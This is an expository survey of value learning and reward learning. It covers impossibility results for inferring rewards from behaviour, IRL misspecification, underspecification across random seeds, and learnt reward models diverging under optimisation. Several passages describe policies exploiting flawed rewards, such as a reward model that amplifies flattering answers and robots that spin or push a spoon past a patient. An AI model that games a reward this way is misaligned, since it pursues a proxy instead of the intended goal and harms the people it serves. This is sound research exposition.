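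The main reply is that a reasonable pair also determines how far each of Nora's actions falls short of what she wants. A program that only reproduces her behaviour doesn't need this information. The reasonable pair must therefore be longer, unless a simple procedure can extract the information from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a procedure, but this is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

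The same discussion included a parallel with physics. The history of the universe is compatible with ordinary laws and initial conditions, but also with an empty beginning and a "law" that lists every event. If the argument about planners worked, it would seem to undermine the use of simplicity in physics too. But a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have largely finished the job, whereas a robot that could predict everything Nora would do still wouldn't know how to help her.

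The degenerate pairs are therefore a serious problem for a simplicity prior, but the argument that they are simpler than the reasonable pair is incomplete. The result about reversal is also weaker than it sounds, because a small difference in complexity can make a large difference in probability. If reversing a pair adds 20 bits, which is tiny compared with the complexity of a human policy, the prior makes the reverse about a million times less likely. Whether simplicity favours the right pair over its reverse depends on constants that nobody has measured.

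Program length may not be the right measure, because brains have to act quickly and a prior that also penalises slow programs might suit them better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that two such measures give similar results. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair can avoid the slow step of checking each action against the policy if its planner can read the reward's program and run the policy directly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

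Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's essay for a series on value learning, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the penalties machine-learning researchers use to favour some models over others, though Shah thinks it suggests that regularisation would fail too.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. In their version, behaviour is what is, and the reward function is what ought to be. The likelihood of a policy given a reward is a sum over planners,

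P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

so it is undefined until someone supplies a prior over planners, P(p).

The comparison fits the question of what a robot should do for Nora better than the question of what she wants. Her wants are arguably facts about her psychology, so inferring them from her behaviour means inferring one kind of fact from another. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* addresses a philosophical version of this problem. It defends David Lewis's theory of how to work out the beliefs and desires of an ordinary man, Karl, without direct access to any facts about his mental life or what his words mean. Even if the theory worked for Nora, the robot would still have to decide whether to serve her wish in the evening or her wish at six in the morning.

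Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions" to choose between compatible pairs, which all produce the same policy. People seem to make such assumptions all the time. They often agree about who is being irrational, although the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

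A follow-up essay, *Normative assumptions*, illustrates these with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. In the third, this exchange is broadcast to the world. The essay classifies the first effect as a bias, the third as rational, and the second as in between. The behaviour has the same form each time, but we assume that people care about how others treat them, especially about public humiliation, and don't care about random numbers.

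Commenters on Armstrong's essay suggested more general constraints: the planner should achieve the reward much better than chance and be quick to compute, and the reward should be simple. Together, these would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But the commenter who proposed them noticed that they might select a reward like increasing entropy, which is simple and which people achieve very effectively. Another objection was that human actions might, for reasons nobody understands yet, make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A learner that assumed people were good at getting what they want would then conclude that they wanted that future.

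### Speech, psychology and the inside of the head

Asking Nora seems easier. Suppose she says at lunch that she regrets snoozing but is glad she set the alarm. If we assume that her statements about regret are accurate, all three degenerate pairs fail. Under the indifferent pair she has nothing to regret, under the greedy pair she should be pleased that she snoozed, and under the anti-greedy pair she should be sorry that she set the alarm.

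The assumption is necessary because speech is also behaviour. The indifferent planner can produce Nora's words as easily as her snoozing. People also lie, follow conventions and misunderstand themselves, so the observer needs to know when to believe them. Asking other people to label the lies raises the same problem, since their labels are statements too.

LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is compatible with this, but implies that communication isn't enough without some assumption about what people's words reveal.

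Shared psychology can supply some of the missing assumptions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) starts from Bayesian models that explain actions as attempts to realise a value, given some beliefs. It proposes that many values are means to more basic ones, which would help an AI to predict values it hasn't observed. For example, if Nora wants to get up early to run before work, she may not care about it when she has a broken ankle. This approach could narrow the possibilities a great deal, but it does so by assuming that people's values and actions fit together fairly rationally.

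An observer might also examine the person's thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may call because she wants to win money and estimates from the cards that she probably will, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

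Alice's algorithm would show whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. But an observer reading the algorithm has to know that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Variables in a brain have no names, so the observer needs a theory of what they represent. Brain data could still rule out many explanations that fit a person's behaviour, as long as the observer has grounds for such a theory.

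### Learning the planner from data

Researchers can try to learn a person's planner, the algorithm they use to choose actions, instead of listing human biases by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planner. This sometimes inferred rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a trainable one introduced errors that far outweighed the benefit. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between flexible learning and knowledge of specific human biases.

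The method doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because it adds assumptions. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, one version assumes that the planner is close to noisily rational. The other learns the planner with supervision, from examples where the reward is already known. For instance, an observer could learn how someone plans by watching them play games with known scores, and then use that planner to infer their values from the rest of their behavior. This works only if they plan in roughly the same way when they aren't playing.

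Biases can even help an observer who knows them to infer a person's values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which correctly modelling structured irrationality allowed better inference than perfectly rational behaviour did. The 2026 paper also criticises methods that assign a single level of rationality to a whole situation. If a question tends to trigger a bias, these methods give less weight to every answer, including those from people who avoided the bias.

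### When the model is only slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. No practical model will be exactly right, so they ask which errors are harmless.

Their result for Boltzmann-rational models is precise. Suppose the learner knows the dynamics and the discount rate, assumes Boltzmann rationality, and needs only a reward with the right optimal policies in the same environment. If the demonstrator really follows some other model, the inferred reward is still good enough for every possible true reward if and only if two conditions hold:

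- The demonstrator takes every action with positive probability in every state.
- In every state, the demonstrator's most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones.

The second condition matters because a Boltzmann-rational learner treats the most frequent action as the best one. In the two-state world, suppose a demonstrator with reward f always tries to go from x but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. A learner that assumes λ = 1 infers from the 90% rate that going is better than staying by log 9, or about 2.2. The true advantage is 0.53, so the learner overestimates it but still identifies the best action. But if Nora wants to get up and snoozes on 80% of mornings, the learner concludes that snoozing is best. The Boltzmann model can therefore identify the best action despite many kinds of noise, but it fails when a bias makes the wrong action the most common one.

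A learner that needs to rank all policies, not just find the best one, can tolerate much less error in its model of the person's behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the Boltzmann model can then be wrong about λ, the noise level, but about no other part of the model. A wrong λ only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Assuming perfect optimality is riskier than assuming Boltzmann rationality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the optimality model isn't robust to any misspecification, and that the entropy-regularised model's robustness falls between the two. A learner that assumes perfect optimality takes the demonstrated actions to be the optimal ones, so whenever that assumption is false, the inferred reward has the wrong optimal actions.

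A demonstrator can depart from the standard models without making a mistake. For example, a person may find two careers impossible to compare and, when forced to choose, pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that such a person can be fully rational and still appear to make noisy errors, with the amount of noise depending on the options. Anyone who assumes one fixed noise level would misinterpret these choices.

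A demonstrator may also still be learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only the action they prefer in each state. Assuming they are Boltzmann-rational gives guarantees about the reward itself, with an error that depends on how often they visit each state. But the paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which is unrealistic for a person with limited abilities.

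*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that new models, like the standard ones, are probably sensitive to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics. The sensitivity to the discount rate comes from potential shaping, which cancels along a path only if the shaping term uses the agent's discount rate.

In the two-state world, suppose the noisy demonstrator uses a discount rate of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.8. One reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly is

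λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − 0.8v(s′),

with v(x) = 0 and v(y) = 100. If the rate really were 0.8, going every time would be optimal. At the true rate of 0.9, the shaping no longer cancels, and leaves an extra reward of 10 for every step that ends in y. The best policy under the inferred reward is then to move to y and stay there. If the learner assumes 0.89 instead, the same thing can happen, but only with rewards about ten times as large. A known limit on the size of rewards would therefore reduce the danger.

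In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen threshold. They also study when a model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Such robustness is hard to achieve if the inferred reward must identify the optimal action. A person who chooses tea over coffee 51% of the time behaves almost identically to one who does so 49% of the time, but a Boltzmann learner infers opposite preferences. The mistake matters little if λ is small, because the two drinks are then worth almost the same to either person.

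## Do models that fit the same data equally well behave differently elsewhere?

Models that fit the same data equally well can behave differently elsewhere, even when nobody has to infer what anyone wants. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina, each labeled with a diagnosis, then tests it on photographs kept out of training. Many networks may do equally well on this test but disagree about photographs from a new camera.

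*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform similarly on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. The pipeline includes the architecture, the training data and the training procedure. If held-out performance is the only criterion, the choice among these models is arbitrary. This does no harm if the models all behave alike wherever they are used, just as ambiguity about a reward function does no harm if every candidate leads to the same policy.

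### Misleading cues and arbitrary choices

Models can also fail in new settings because the most accurate predictor for the training data relies on a feature that is missing elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that a photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate predictor for these photographs has to use the ink. It will then do badly in a clinic where nobody has marked the lesions yet. Training the network again from another random starting point won't fix this structural failure, because every model that predicts these photographs as well as possible relies on the ink.

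Now suppose that a lesion's appearance is always enough to diagnose it correctly, and that doctors ink every cancerous lesion and no others. A model can use the lesion's appearance, the ink or both and be equally accurate on held-out photographs, so the pipeline can't use accuracy to select a model that ignores the ink. If it returns one that relies on the ink, any resulting failure comes from underspecification.

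We can tell the two apart by training the network several times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. If some networks rely on the ink much more than others but are equally accurate, the data doesn't force them to use it.

Differences between runs can show that the data allow more than one solution, but agreement doesn't rule that out. If ink is easier to learn than the look of a lesion, every run may rely on the ink even though the data don't require it. A fault shared by all the runs can therefore come from a shared inductive bias as well as from a misleading cue.

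### An epidemic with two futures

D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemiology. A population of N people consists of S who are susceptible to a disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The numbers change over time according to

dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D,  dR/dt = I/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious on average. A forecaster sees the number of infections during the first weeks and wants to predict the rest.

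Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference, but not β or D separately.

The separate values of β and D matter later, when fewer people are left to infect. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/(βD). Here are two diseases, with numbers chosen for illustration, that look the same at first.

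| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth per day | Share still susceptible at the peak | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 10% | 83% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 10% | 33% | 30% |

In a city of a million people, the first disease would have about 15,000 people infected at its peak and the second about 300,000. In this example the equations are exactly right and the early data contain no noise, so neither a better model nor more careful counting in the first weeks would help.

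A learning algorithm still returns a single pair of values. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, which improves an initial guess step by step, the forecast depended on the initial guess for D. Drawing the guesses from a different distribution also changed the distribution of forecasts. If a forecaster runs the algorithm a thousand times, the spread of the forecasts therefore partly reflects how the guesses were drawn. Measuring how long a few patients stay infectious would help much more than rerunning the algorithm.

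### Fifty networks from one recipe

For deep networks, nobody can write down the set of equally good models, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it. They hold the architecture and training data fixed, train the model many times with different seeds or another arbitrary change, and confirm that the resulting models perform nearly equally well on held-out data. They then run stress tests, which check behaviour that the held-out test doesn't. A stress test might compare accuracy across groups of patients, use images from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

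In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on labelled photographs from ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on the JFT-300M dataset. One stress test, ImageNet-C, corrupts the held-out photographs, for example by pixelating them. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

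| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary photographs and 11 points on pixelated ones. The number of test images can't explain the larger gap, because ImageNet-C uses corrupted versions of the same photographs. Held-out accuracy didn't predict which ResNets would be more accurate on the corrupted images, so choosing the one with the highest held-out score would not have helped.

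Two ResNets disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 16% of ImageNet images. But their error rate also rose from 24% to 74%, and models that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree. The copies' accuracies are better evidence of real differences. On ObjectNet, they varied more than they would if errors fell on the copies at random (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but on ImageNet they did not.

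D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the 340-million-parameter language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, using different random seeds. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a model might instead rely on stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a model's sensitivity to the pronoun's gender and the percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of models, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. More accurate models were hardly any more or less likely to follow the stereotypes, so accuracy on this task didn't depend on them.

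Medical models also show this pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Ten retina models that differed only in how fine-tuning began performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a new type of camera. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the difference in spread was still significant after accounting for the smaller sample (p = 0.007). Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions also varied in accuracy within some skin types, but only one of the four types tested showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). If there were only noise, four tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

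### What related terms count

Statisticians noticed long before this that many models can fit the same data. In 2001 Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Later researchers turned this observation into quantities they could measure. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives a common definition of the Rashomon set around a baseline model h₀:

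S(h₀) = all models h in a given class with error(h) < error(h₀) + ε,

where the errors are averages over the data and ε is a small tolerance. Predictive multiplicity exists if some model in this set disagrees with h₀ on at least one input. For example, if two models each make the wrong prediction for 10 out of 100 loan applicants, they may disagree about none of the applicants or about as many as 20.

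| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Rashomon set | All models in a class with nearly the same error on the data |
| Predictive multiplicity | Conflicting predictions for the same input by models in that set |
| Shortcut learning | Rules that do well on held-out data but differ from the intended solution |
| Underspecification | Models with similar held-out performance that a given pipeline could return |

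The Rashomon set can include models that no training run would find, while underspecification concerns the models a pipeline can return. Predictive multiplicity doesn't require a new setting, since two models can disagree about ordinary applicants. A model that has to judge whether one sentence implies another can score well by counting the words they share, which is an example of what Robert Geirhos and colleagues named "shortcut learning". Every run may learn the same shortcut, or different runs may learn different ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the seed can change how much a model relies on a shortcut.

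Researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple models, such as small decision trees. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that they have to sample it for neural networks, for instance by changing seeds or perturbing the weights. A small sample may be enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) took one measure of conflict from a set of roughly two million models and closely reproduced it with far fewer models, as long as the sample reflected variation in the dataset as well as in the model's parameters. Experiments that vary only the seed may therefore miss much of the disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues note this limitation in their own experiments, which didn't vary choices such as the batch size and the optimisation algorithm.

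### Does the spread shrink in larger models?

ResNet-50 and BERT are small by today's standards. Retraining a large language model many times is expensive, so most of the direct evidence still comes from small models, although *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times.

Held-out performance is very stable across random seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of about 0.008. But models with similar scores can give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. If chance agreement is 25%, two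 runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for small models.

They also found large differences in gender bias scores, but attributed these to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. The stereotype results for BERT could have the same problem. In those results, however, models that shared a pretraining run tended to have similar scores after fine-tuning, which is harder to explain as measurement noise.

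Larger models do become more alike in some ways. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word predictions differed between runs with different seeds over the course of training. The runs diverged early on, then those of larger models slowly converged again, while those of the smallest models never did. For rare words, however, the runs ended training further apart than they began. A developer who looks only at average similarity could miss this, since common words make up most of any text.

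The effect of scale is more complicated outside the training distribution. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the proportion that succeeded generally rose with size. Networks with only one layer all failed on the longer sums, despite perfect accuracy at the lengths they had trained on. They behaved alike because they shared a limitation, so a narrow spread across runs doesn't always mean that the models generalize well.

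The same researchers took Qwen2.5 language models, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training each model from 80 different resets. When multiple-choice exam questions made up 10% of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't answer in the right format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or more. This is evidence that increasing model size can remove a split, but the test measured a basic skill, and the 80 versions of each model shared most of their pretraining.

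Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found large swings in the behavior of a much bigger model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3-32B. Their prompts contained solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The model could do the arithmetic or continue the sequence. After training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), it got 81% of the final sums right. At 2.19 trillion it got 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it got 81.7%. Its accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training.

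These were snapshots of one training run, so they don't measure variation between seeds, and the prompts were meant to tempt the model into a mistake. But they show that a developer could be choosing between two snapshots with similar ordinary scores that behave very differently. The larger model did the task properly more often than the 7-billion-parameter version, which failed some tasks at nearly every snapshot. Wen and colleagues report that larger models show the same instability on harder tasks. Together with the addition experiment, this suggests that the spread is widest for skills a model is on the edge of learning. Scaling up makes a model more reliable at those skills and less predictable at harder ones that smaller models couldn't do at all.

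### Pretraining and data

Starting from the same pretrained model makes fine-tuned models more alike. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that patterns of refusal across requests had a correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.779 when the training data differed too. So a shared pretrained model reduces the observed differences mainly because every copy inherits the same arbitrary outcome of pretraining. A company that fine-tunes one model ten times and gets ten similar results has learnt little about what another pretraining run would have produced.

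Some variation can remain even then. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

Models that behave alike may also respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained language model different final portions of pretraining data, then the same instruction training. The copies scored within about one percentage point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. After an identical round of preference training, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in the copy that had finished pretraining on ordinary web text, and by 24 points in the copy that had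 finished on safety-related text. Because the copies were trained on different data, this is not underspecification in the strict sense, but it does show that tests of current behaviour can miss differences that affect how models respond to further training. The effect nearly disappeared when the final portion was a tiny fraction of all the training data.

The evidence that diverse data alone shrink the spread is weak. BiT was trained on a very large image collection, and its copies still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed. Data that bear directly on the ambiguous behaviour seem to help more. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 of the smaller Qwen models scored at about the guessing rate or better. Wen and colleagues also stabilised the behaviour of OLMo3-32B by training it further on selected data, and could steer it towards either arithmetic or copying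 the pattern. In both cases, the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to settle.

### Are the differences harmless?

Much of the difference in test scores between training runs is luck on the particular test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 copies of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the copies that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so a developer who retrains until the test score goes up is mostly selecting lucky runs. Jordan estimates that true accuracy on images of this kind had a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs, and 0.034 for ImageNet.

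Jordan's results are less reassuring in two other cases. On ImageNet-Sketch, which differs from the training photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. For fine-tuned copies of the large version of BERT, which trains unstably, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. A difference of 0.257 points is still small for many purposes, but other shifts, such as the pixelated photographs, produced much larger differences.

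Models with the same average accuracy can also get different cases wrong. In Jordan's experiment, 36% of the networks classified one image correctly, so the result for that image depended largely on the seed. A loan applicant whose result depended on the seed in this way would have reason to object, even if the bank's overall error rate stayed the same. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that such variation is especially large near decision boundaries and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

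Having several good models to choose from can also be useful. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues that conflicting predictions can do harm in medical or legal decisions but aren't inherently bad. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points to methods that search the Rashomon set for models that discriminate less. A developer can switch to one of these models with little loss of accuracy.

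D'Amour and colleagues report a similar opportunity in a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on when staff ordered blood tests, which can differ between hospitals, and the degree of dependence varied with the random seed. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on held-out patients. They warn that averaging the equally accurate models may not work as well as choosing one carefully, because some of them generalise poorly. To choose, the developer has to know which behaviour matters and have a test for it. The same is true of choosing a reward model, which may have to score answers unlike any that raters have compared.

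## Do learned reward models diverge once they are optimised?

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with raters on comparisons kept out of training. They then use it to train a policy, which changes the answers the reward model has to score. The policy produces more of whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates but that were too rare in the comparisons for anyone to notice.

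Suppose one in every thousand of a language model's answers does nothing but flatter the user. Two reward models score every ordinary answer close to 0 and rank these answers identically, but the first also gives flattery 0, while the second gives it 10. Only about 2 in every 1,000 test comparisons include a flattering answer, so the reward models' accuracies can differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The usual training objective with β = 1 weights each answer by exp(r), where r is its score. Under this objective, the first reward model leaves flattery at 0.1% of answers, and the second raises it to 96%.

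Weaker optimisation does less damage. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The second reward model picks flattery 1.6% of the time when n = 16 and 63% of the time when n = 1,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy is not enough, because a reward model also has to be reliable on the kinds of answers that optimisation selects.

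### Three robots with accurate rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of this problem. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers knew the true reward for each task, but the learner did not. To get a range of good and bad behaviour, they replaced anywhere from none to all of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. This produced 324 paths for each task, and they used the true reward to determine the better path in each of the 52,326 possible pairs.

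They trained a small network on these comparisons, tested it on 1,770 pairs of new paths, and then trained a policy to maximise the network's output.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learnt reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the network had learnt to reward the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. With the mouth at 0, positions in front of it are negative and positions behind it are positive. A reward for being close would give −20 at 20 cm in front, 0 at the mouth and −10 at 10 cm behind. A reward equal to the signed position would give −20, 0 and +10 at the same points. The two agree everywhere in front of the mouth, where nearly all the recorded paths stayed. A robot that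 maximises the signed reward pushes the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

A policy can also fail because its own training went wrong. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learnt reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, the first policy scored 277 and the second only 124. Under the true reward, the first scored −27 and the second 129. Policy training had therefore succeeded in maximising the learnt reward, but that reward was wrong. The other two tasks gave the same result.

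In a fourth task, running with a simulated two-legged body, the learnt reward by contrast ranked the policies correctly, and policy training was at fault. With the largest dataset, the learnt reward gave 816 to the good policy and 191 to the policy trained on that reward. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

More comparisons helped in some tasks. Increasing them from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%, and scratching hardly improved. The network could learn less from these 52,326 comparisons than from the same number of independent ones, because they all came from 324 paths generated in the same way. Another thousand paths generated that way would include very few with the spoon behind the head.

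The reaching arm learnt to fold up and spin. Fast rotation was slightly associated with high reward in the data, and the policy spun much faster than any recorded path. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the network's inputs greatly improved reaching. This didn't help with feeding, because the distance to the mouth matters there and the network's only error was in its sign.

A larger network didn't reliably help either. In one comparison, the reward it learned was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the original data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233, on a standard measure), but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited (0.707 against 0.598). Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but it did even worse because the penalty gave it something else to exploit.

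### Wrong labels and missing inputs

The labels in these experiments contained no errors, and the inputs included everything the true reward depended on, so the failures came from ambiguity. With 324 paths, the wrong reward fitted almost as well as the right one. This was not quite the strict kind of ambiguity, which remains even with unlimited data. Some of the paths were completely random, so an unlimited number of them would probably have shown enough spoons behind heads to tell the two rewards apart.

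Tien and colleagues separately tested noisy labels by simulating raters who made Bradley–Terry errors, which left about 3% of the labels wrong. Accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high, but the policies did much worse, and adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make them worse still. Noise and ambiguity may compound each other, because if only a handful of comparisons show what is wrong with the signed distance, a few bad labels can cancel them out.

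Systematic errors are harder to detect than random ones because the held-out labels contain them too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines errors that arise when raters' condition shifts their choices in a consistent direction. The data then clearly support one incorrect reward. If the bias changes the difference between two answers' learnt rewards by Δr, it changes the odds between those answers after optimisation by a factor of exp(Δr/β). With β = 0.1, a shift of 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of about 150.

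A reward model may also lack an input it needs. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. Extra comparisons can't fix this, because the network receives the same inputs whether the spoon is full or empty.

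### Twenty-five reward models from one dataset

If several rewards fit the data, the random seed may determine which one a network learns. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this in small gridworlds. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves. On paths that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water indicates success as well as reaching the goal does, but an agent can get still water by stopping anywhere.

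Each method's average result over five seeds depended mainly on how many of the runs had learnt to reward the wrong feature. In a gridworld with lava, standard training had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Choosing comparisons that would reduce uncertainty about the reward, and using them to build a full ranking, raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The statistical evidence for an improvement across the tasks was fairly weak.

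Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a much larger experiment on language models. They pretrained T5 with five random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, either of summaries of Reddit posts or of an assistant's replies. In the third, the reward model judged whether a summary was consistent with its source.

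Within each group of 25, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries or replies, they chose different ones 55–61% of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed disagreed about 30–45% of the time.

Two models can choose different summaries that are almost equally good, so the scores show how much the disagreement matters better than these percentages alone. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the chosen summary 2.21 higher than a typical one. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models that shared its pretraining seed and 1.68, about a quarter less than the original 2.21, when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. This gap did not shrink in larger models.

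Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the original data than best-of-n sampling did, and the reward models' rankings of its outputs diverged more as training continued. The divergence was greatest when the penalty for leaving the original policy was weak and when the reward models had different pretraining seeds.

### What ensembles repaired

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should help. But comparisons don't determine the constant added to all of a model's scores for a prompt, so the median or minimum score across several models could be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

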